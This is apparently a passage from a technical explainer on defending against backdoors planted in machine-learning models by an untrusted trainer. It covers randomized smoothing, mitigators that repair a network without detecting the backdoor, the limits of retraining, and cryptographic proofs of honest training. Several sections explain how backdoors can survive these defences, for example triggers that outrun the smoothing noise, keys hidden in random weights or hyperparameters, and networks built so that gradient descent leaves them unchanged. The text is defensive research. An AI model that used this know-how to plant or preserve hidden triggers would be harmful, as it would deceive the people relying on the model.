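Here $h$ is a score between $-1$ and $1$, and $t$ consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used this method against adversarial examples in 2019. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed it as a defence against a dishonest trainer.

Suppose inputs are single numbers, and a backdoored network gives every input a score of $-1$ except those between 3.00 and 3.01, which get a score of 1. A customer at 2.95 can get a loan by changing their input to 3.005. But with $\sigma = 1$, a noisy copy of 3.005 falls between 3.00 and 3.01 only 0.4% of the time, so the average score of its noisy copies is $-0.992$ and the bank refuses the loan.

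The same thing happens whatever the network looks like. The smoothed score at $x$ averages the network's scores under a bell curve centred on $x$, and moving the input only shifts the curve. If the input moves by 0.1 and $\sigma$ is 1, the old and new curves overlap by 96%. At worst, the network gives 1 throughout the part that one curve gains and $-1$ throughout the part it loses, which changes the average by 0.08. In any number of dimensions, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that

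$$|\bar h(x) - \bar h(x')| \;\le\; \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|.$$

This is consistent with the limits on certifiers, because the bank is now certifying a new function built from Snoogle's network rather than the network itself. The new function changes slowly by construction.

The bank can't compute the average exactly, but it can estimate it. About 1,060 runs of the network bring the estimate within 0.1 of the true average with 99% confidence, and about 106,000 runs bring it within 0.01.

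### When the trigger outruns the noise

Now suppose the trigger moves the input from 0 to 6, and the network outputs 1 for every input between 3 and 9. With $\sigma = 1$, noise added to 6 almost never moves the input out of that range, so the smoothed score at the trigger is 0.995, while the score at 0 is still about $-0.997$. The backdoor therefore works as well after smoothing as it did before. In one dimension, such a wide range would probably include ordinary inputs and show up in testing, but in many dimensions the region around a trigger can contain almost no ordinary inputs.

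More noise would help, but it also blurs the network's legitimate decisions. If the correct score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the inputs are uniformly distributed over some region, smoothing adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ to the network's average error. The factor $\sqrt d$ appears because the noise affects every coordinate. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma = 1$, the noise moves an input by about 100, but the theorem guarantees a change in score below 1/4 only for triggers that move it by at most 0.065. A sharper calculation raises this limit to 0.31, still about 320 times smaller than the distance the noise moves the input.

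The actual loss of accuracy may be much smaller than this bound, because noise in thousands of pixels partly cancels out. The bank can measure the actual loss on held-out applications. The smoothed function resists small changes to the input even if the assumptions about the data are false. But the bank has to choose $\sigma$ without knowing how much the triggers change an input. A trainer who knows $\sigma$ can design triggers that make larger changes, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that the signature backdoor can be made to tolerate moderate noise.

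Smoothing also fails on both main types of backdoor hidden in random weights. In a random-feature network, noise large enough to cover a key of length 45 would make the classifier useless, because the average score falls almost to zero once the noise moves the input by about 1. With the colliding inputs of Bogdanov and colleagues, the output instead changes too little when the input changes, and averaging cannot restore a difference that the first layer has removed.

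Finally, a slowly changing function can still be wrong. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* gives the example of a tax office whose model contains a secret blacklist. If the trainer corrupts the answers for a person's tax return and all nearby inputs, smoothing averages only corrupted answers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Shafi Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who wrote that paper, proposed a remedy that avoids this problem. It queries the network far from the suspicious input, at points that look like ordinary data, where the network is known to be accurate. Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 backdoor paper, compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs whether or not anyone can see them.

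The idea goes back to work on correcting faulty programs around 1990. Suppose that the right answer to $x$ is $ax$ in arithmetic that wraps around at 100, for some unknown whole number $a$. A network gives this answer on 95% of inputs, but an attacker has chosen the other 5%. To find the answer for $x = 37$, pick a random number, say 80, and ask the network about 80 and about $37 - 80$, which wraps around to 57. The two answers should add up to the answer for 37, because

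$$80a + 57a = 137a = 37a \pmod{100}.$$

Each of the two questions, taken alone, is a uniformly random number, so the network gets it wrong at most 5% of the time, and the sum is wrong at most 10% of the time. With 101 repetitions, the most common answer is wrong with probability below $10^{-13}$. The method does not rely on the network's answer at the input 37, so what the attacker did to that input does not matter.

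The four researchers define two versions of the task. A global mitigator uses the suspect network to produce an entire clean model. A local mitigator takes one input and returns only the answer that a clean model would give. In either case, security means that the result hardly depends on which accurate network the trainer supplied. For a global mitigator, let $\mathcal{G}$ be the distribution of the models it produces. For every data distribution there must be a clean distribution $\mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}}$, fixed without reference to the suspect network, such that

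$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mathcal{G}, \mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}}) \le \mathrm{negl}(s)$$

where $s$ is the security parameter. A bank could meet this definition by throwing Snoogle's network away and training its own, so a mitigator is useful only if it takes less data or computation than that.

### A global repair

The global method applies to rules on $n$ bits, each written as $+1$ or $-1$. Any such rule is a weighted sum of parities, the products of subsets of the bits. For example, a rule that approves a loan when at least two of three conditions hold is

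$$h(x) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3.$$

A rule is $\tau$-heavy if every weight that isn't zero has size at least $\tau$. This one has $\tau = 1/2$.

Suppose that inputs are uniformly random, and that both the suspect network $f$ and the true labels are close to a $\tau$-heavy rule $h$, with a mean squared error of at most $(\tau/6)^2$. By Parseval's identity, the squared differences between the weights of $f$ and $h$ add up to their mean squared difference:

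$$\sum_S \big(\hat f(S) - \hat h(S)\big)^2 = \mathbf{E}\big[(f(x)-h(x))^2\big] \le 4\Big(\frac{\tau}{6}\Big)^2 = \Big(\frac{\tau}{3}\Big)^2.$$

So Snoogle cannot have shifted any single weight by more than $\tau/3$. In the example, each of the four parities in the rule still has a weight of at least 1/3 in the network, and every other parity has at most 1/6. A 1989 algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin can find the four heavy parities by querying the network, and it finds the same four whichever accurate network Snoogle delivered. The bank then estimates their weights from labelled examples that it trusts, so the final model takes only the list of parities from Snoogle's network.

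Because the method uses only queries, it works as well on a network that contains a signature verifier or has been obfuscated. It can also be faster than learning from scratch. For example, it handles decision trees of depth $\log_2 n$, which are $2/n$-heavy, in polynomial time, whereas the standard algorithm for learning them from random examples takes about $n^{\log n}$ steps.

However, the theorem applies only to extremely accurate networks. For decision trees on 1,000 bits, the network can be wrong on at most about one input in 36 million, and confirming that would take more than 100 million labelled examples. The true labels must also follow the rule that closely, so the theorem doesn't apply to lending, where one applicant may repay and another with an identical application may default.

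### Local repairs

The local methods handle numerical predictions when the correct answer is nearly a linear function of $n$ inputs and the inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region. The mitigator picks two random points on a straight line through the customer's input $x^*$, runs the network on both, and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to estimate the correct answer at $x^*$. It repeats this and takes the median of the estimates.

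As in the example with $37a$, each point must look like a random input on its own. In a ball of radius 1, a random point lies at distance $r$ from the centre with density $nr^{n-1}$, so for $n = 100$ half of all points are more than 0.993 from the centre. The mitigator therefore has to favour the outer end of the line accordingly, rather than pick points uniformly along it.

This makes the extrapolation sensitive to small errors. If $x^*$ is at the centre, typical query points might lie at distances 0.98 and 0.99. Suppose the network's answers there are off by 0.001 in opposite directions. Extending the line back to the centre then gives an error of

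$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.98 \times 0.001}{0.99 - 0.98} = 0.197,$$

almost 200 times as large. In general the error grows by a factor proportional to $n$. To guarantee an answer within 0.1 for $n = 100$, the network must be within 0.00005 of the truth on most inputs. In return, the number of queries does not depend on $n$ and the mitigator needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch takes at least on the order of $n$ of them.

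Within the guaranteed range, an attacker can still push the answer up or down. A second version removes this bias if the noise in the true labels is harmless and the bank has some labelled examples. The mitigator uses these examples to measure the attacker's average shift in the answers, then subtracts it. This reduces the growth in error from about $n$ to $n^{0.9}$, or from 10,000 to about 4,000 when $n = 10{,}000$.

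The method extends to polynomials of degree $k$ by using $k+1$ points on the line, but the error can then grow by a factor of about $(nk^2)^k$. With 100 inputs and degree 3, that factor is 729 million, ignoring constants.

All these results require an assumption about the data, but none about the network except its accuracy, which the bank can test. This reverses the roles in the runtime game of Christiano and colleagues, since here the data comes from nature and the attacker may pick any input. Some restriction on the data is unavoidable, because if the correct answers have no structure, the network's answer on one input reveals nothing about any other. The four researchers call their results preliminary, and ask whether broader families of real data have enough structure and whether reading the weights would help.

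### Training the network further

A client might hope to wash out a backdoor by training the delivered network a little more on its own data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this can fail completely. Any network $N$ has a counterpart $N'$ that computes exactly the same function, has one more layer and is at most a constant factor larger, and satisfies

$$\nabla_{\mathbf w}\, \ell(N'_{\mathbf w}) = 0$$

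for every loss function $\ell$, where $\mathbf w$ is the list of weights. Gradient descent moves weights in proportion to this gradient, so it leaves $N'$ unchanged however long it runs and whatever data the client uses.

The theorem does not guarantee that $N'$ looks normal. A client who runs one training step and finds that no weight has changed has good reason to reject the network. The theorem also covers only gradient descent on the delivered weights, not changing many weights at random or training a new network on the old one's outputs.

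Most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive further training for a simpler reason. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature, so the verifier rejects every example in the client's data, and small changes to its weights don't affect the loss. Training to reduce the loss therefore leaves the verifier unchanged, while the rest of the network learns normally.

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors would survive repair. The random-feature backdoor survives any retraining of the output weights, but small changes to the first layer destroy it. A client could therefore remove it by adding random noise to the first-layer weights. Noise of about 0.01 per weight is enough to break a backdoor with a key of length 45. For an input of length 1, that noise shifts each feature's angle by only about a hundredth of a turn, so accuracy would hardly suffer.

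The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues should withstand small changes to the weights better. With 10,000 inputs and 100 rows, random shifts of 0.0001 in the first-layer weights would raise the length of $Az$ from practically zero to about 0.1. The cancellation would no longer be near-perfect, but the key would still produce collisions, with first-layer outputs about a hundred times closer together than if a single input had changed by 1. A client who follows their recipe also never trains that layer.

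### Proving that the training was honest

Instead of repairing the network, the bank can ask Snoogle to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Cryptographers call this verifiable delegation. Snoogle first commits to the data and the starting weights by publishing a short string that fixes them without revealing them. It then proves that each training step follows from the previous one, and that the last step produced the delivered network.

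Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. For example, a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 checks whether the product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices $A$ and $B$ is $C$ by picking a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and comparing $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. This takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. If $C$ is wrong, the two sides differ at least half the time, so 20 repetitions miss an error with probability below one in a million. Proofs of training use more elaborate tests of this kind for matrix products and table lookups for other operations. A zero-knowledge version also hides the data and weights from the client.

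Proving that the training steps were carried out correctly does not rule out a backdoor, because the backdoors in random weights enter through the random numbers. *VeriLoRA* (2025), for example, proves that all the stages of a popular method for fine-tuning language models were carried out correctly. The method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. But the protocol takes the original model and the random starting values of the added matrices as inputs, so the proof would still be valid if either already contained a backdoor.

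Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to close this gap. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly if at least one is honest. The client can supply them easily, since a 256-bit seed and a public pseudorandom generator can produce as many as the training needs. If the trainer picks the seed, proving that the weights came from it is not enough, because the trainer can try a million seeds and keep one with a one-in-a-million property.

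Two parties who distrust each other can still generate randomness jointly, using a method Manuel Blum described in 1981. Snoogle commits to a random string, say 1011. The bank then announces its own, say 0110. Snoogle opens its commitment, and both use the bitwise sum, 1101. Snoogle can't change its string after seeing the bank's, and the bank can't see Snoogle's before choosing, so the result is random if either is honest. Snoogle can still refuse to open the commitment when it dislikes the outcome, so the bank should treat a refusal as cheating.

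If a network's first layer never changes, the bank hardly needs a proof, because it can regenerate the layer from the agreed seed and compare it with the one Snoogle delivered. This blocks both the random-feature backdoor and the colliding inputs. When the layer is drawn honestly, a random-feature network has no backdoor key, and although a compressing matrix still has collisions, Snoogle doesn't know any and has no efficient way to find them.

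### What proofs of training cost

When training changes every weight, the bank needs a proof of the whole run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that this is much harder than proving a single answer from a finished model, because training is long, often random, and builds each step on the last. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compared the published costs of earlier systems with their own method for language models:

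| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 s | 0.13 s |
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 328 s | 0.006 s |
| zkLLMPoT | One evaluation of a finished model | 13 billion | 131 s | under 0.5 s |

Of the work compared here that proved the training itself, Kaizen (2024) used the largest network. At its speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years. The language models in Kaneko's experiments were about 700 to 900 times larger than Kaizen's network.

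Fine-tuning takes less computation to prove when it changes only a small set of added weights. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, depending on how many weights were trainable. At the faster rate, proving 10,000 steps would take just under two days, and a laptop can check the final proof in about 0.2 seconds. Such a proof covers only the fine-tuning, not the original model's training.

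In the 13-billion-parameter result, the trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor then picks test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. Despite the system's name, this does not check training. The order of events stops the trainer from tailoring the model to the test, but the test is a cryptographic version of the bank's check on held-out applications, which a backdoored model would pass. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of safety or origin. The time reported for this result is also a sum of separate measurements of the main operations.

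A client can avoid these proofs by having an auditor repeat the training and compare the results. That takes as much computing power as the original run, and the auditor must reproduce its rounding errors on different hardware.

### When the trainer also chooses the method

Verifiable delegation suits a client who knows exactly which training procedure to run and lacks only the computing power. But many clients hire a company like Snoogle for its expertise, and Goldwasser and colleagues left that case unsolved.

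A proof of training shows only that a particular procedure produced the network. If Snoogle's procedure trains a classifier honestly and then attaches a signature verifier, Snoogle can follow it exactly and prove that it did, and the network will still have a backdoor. The bank would therefore have to examine the procedure itself. This is easier than examining the weights if the procedure is a short, readable program, but not if it includes a large pre-trained model or long lists of unexplained constants.

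The bank could insist on a published training method and let Snoogle choose only the settings, such as the number of layers and the size of each training step. Twenty settings stored as 32-bit numbers would still hold 640 bits, enough to hide a 256-bit key, although no known backdoor with a cryptographic guarantee is planted this way. Rounding the settings to a few standard values would remove most of this capacity, but it would also remove some of the tuning that the bank is paying for.
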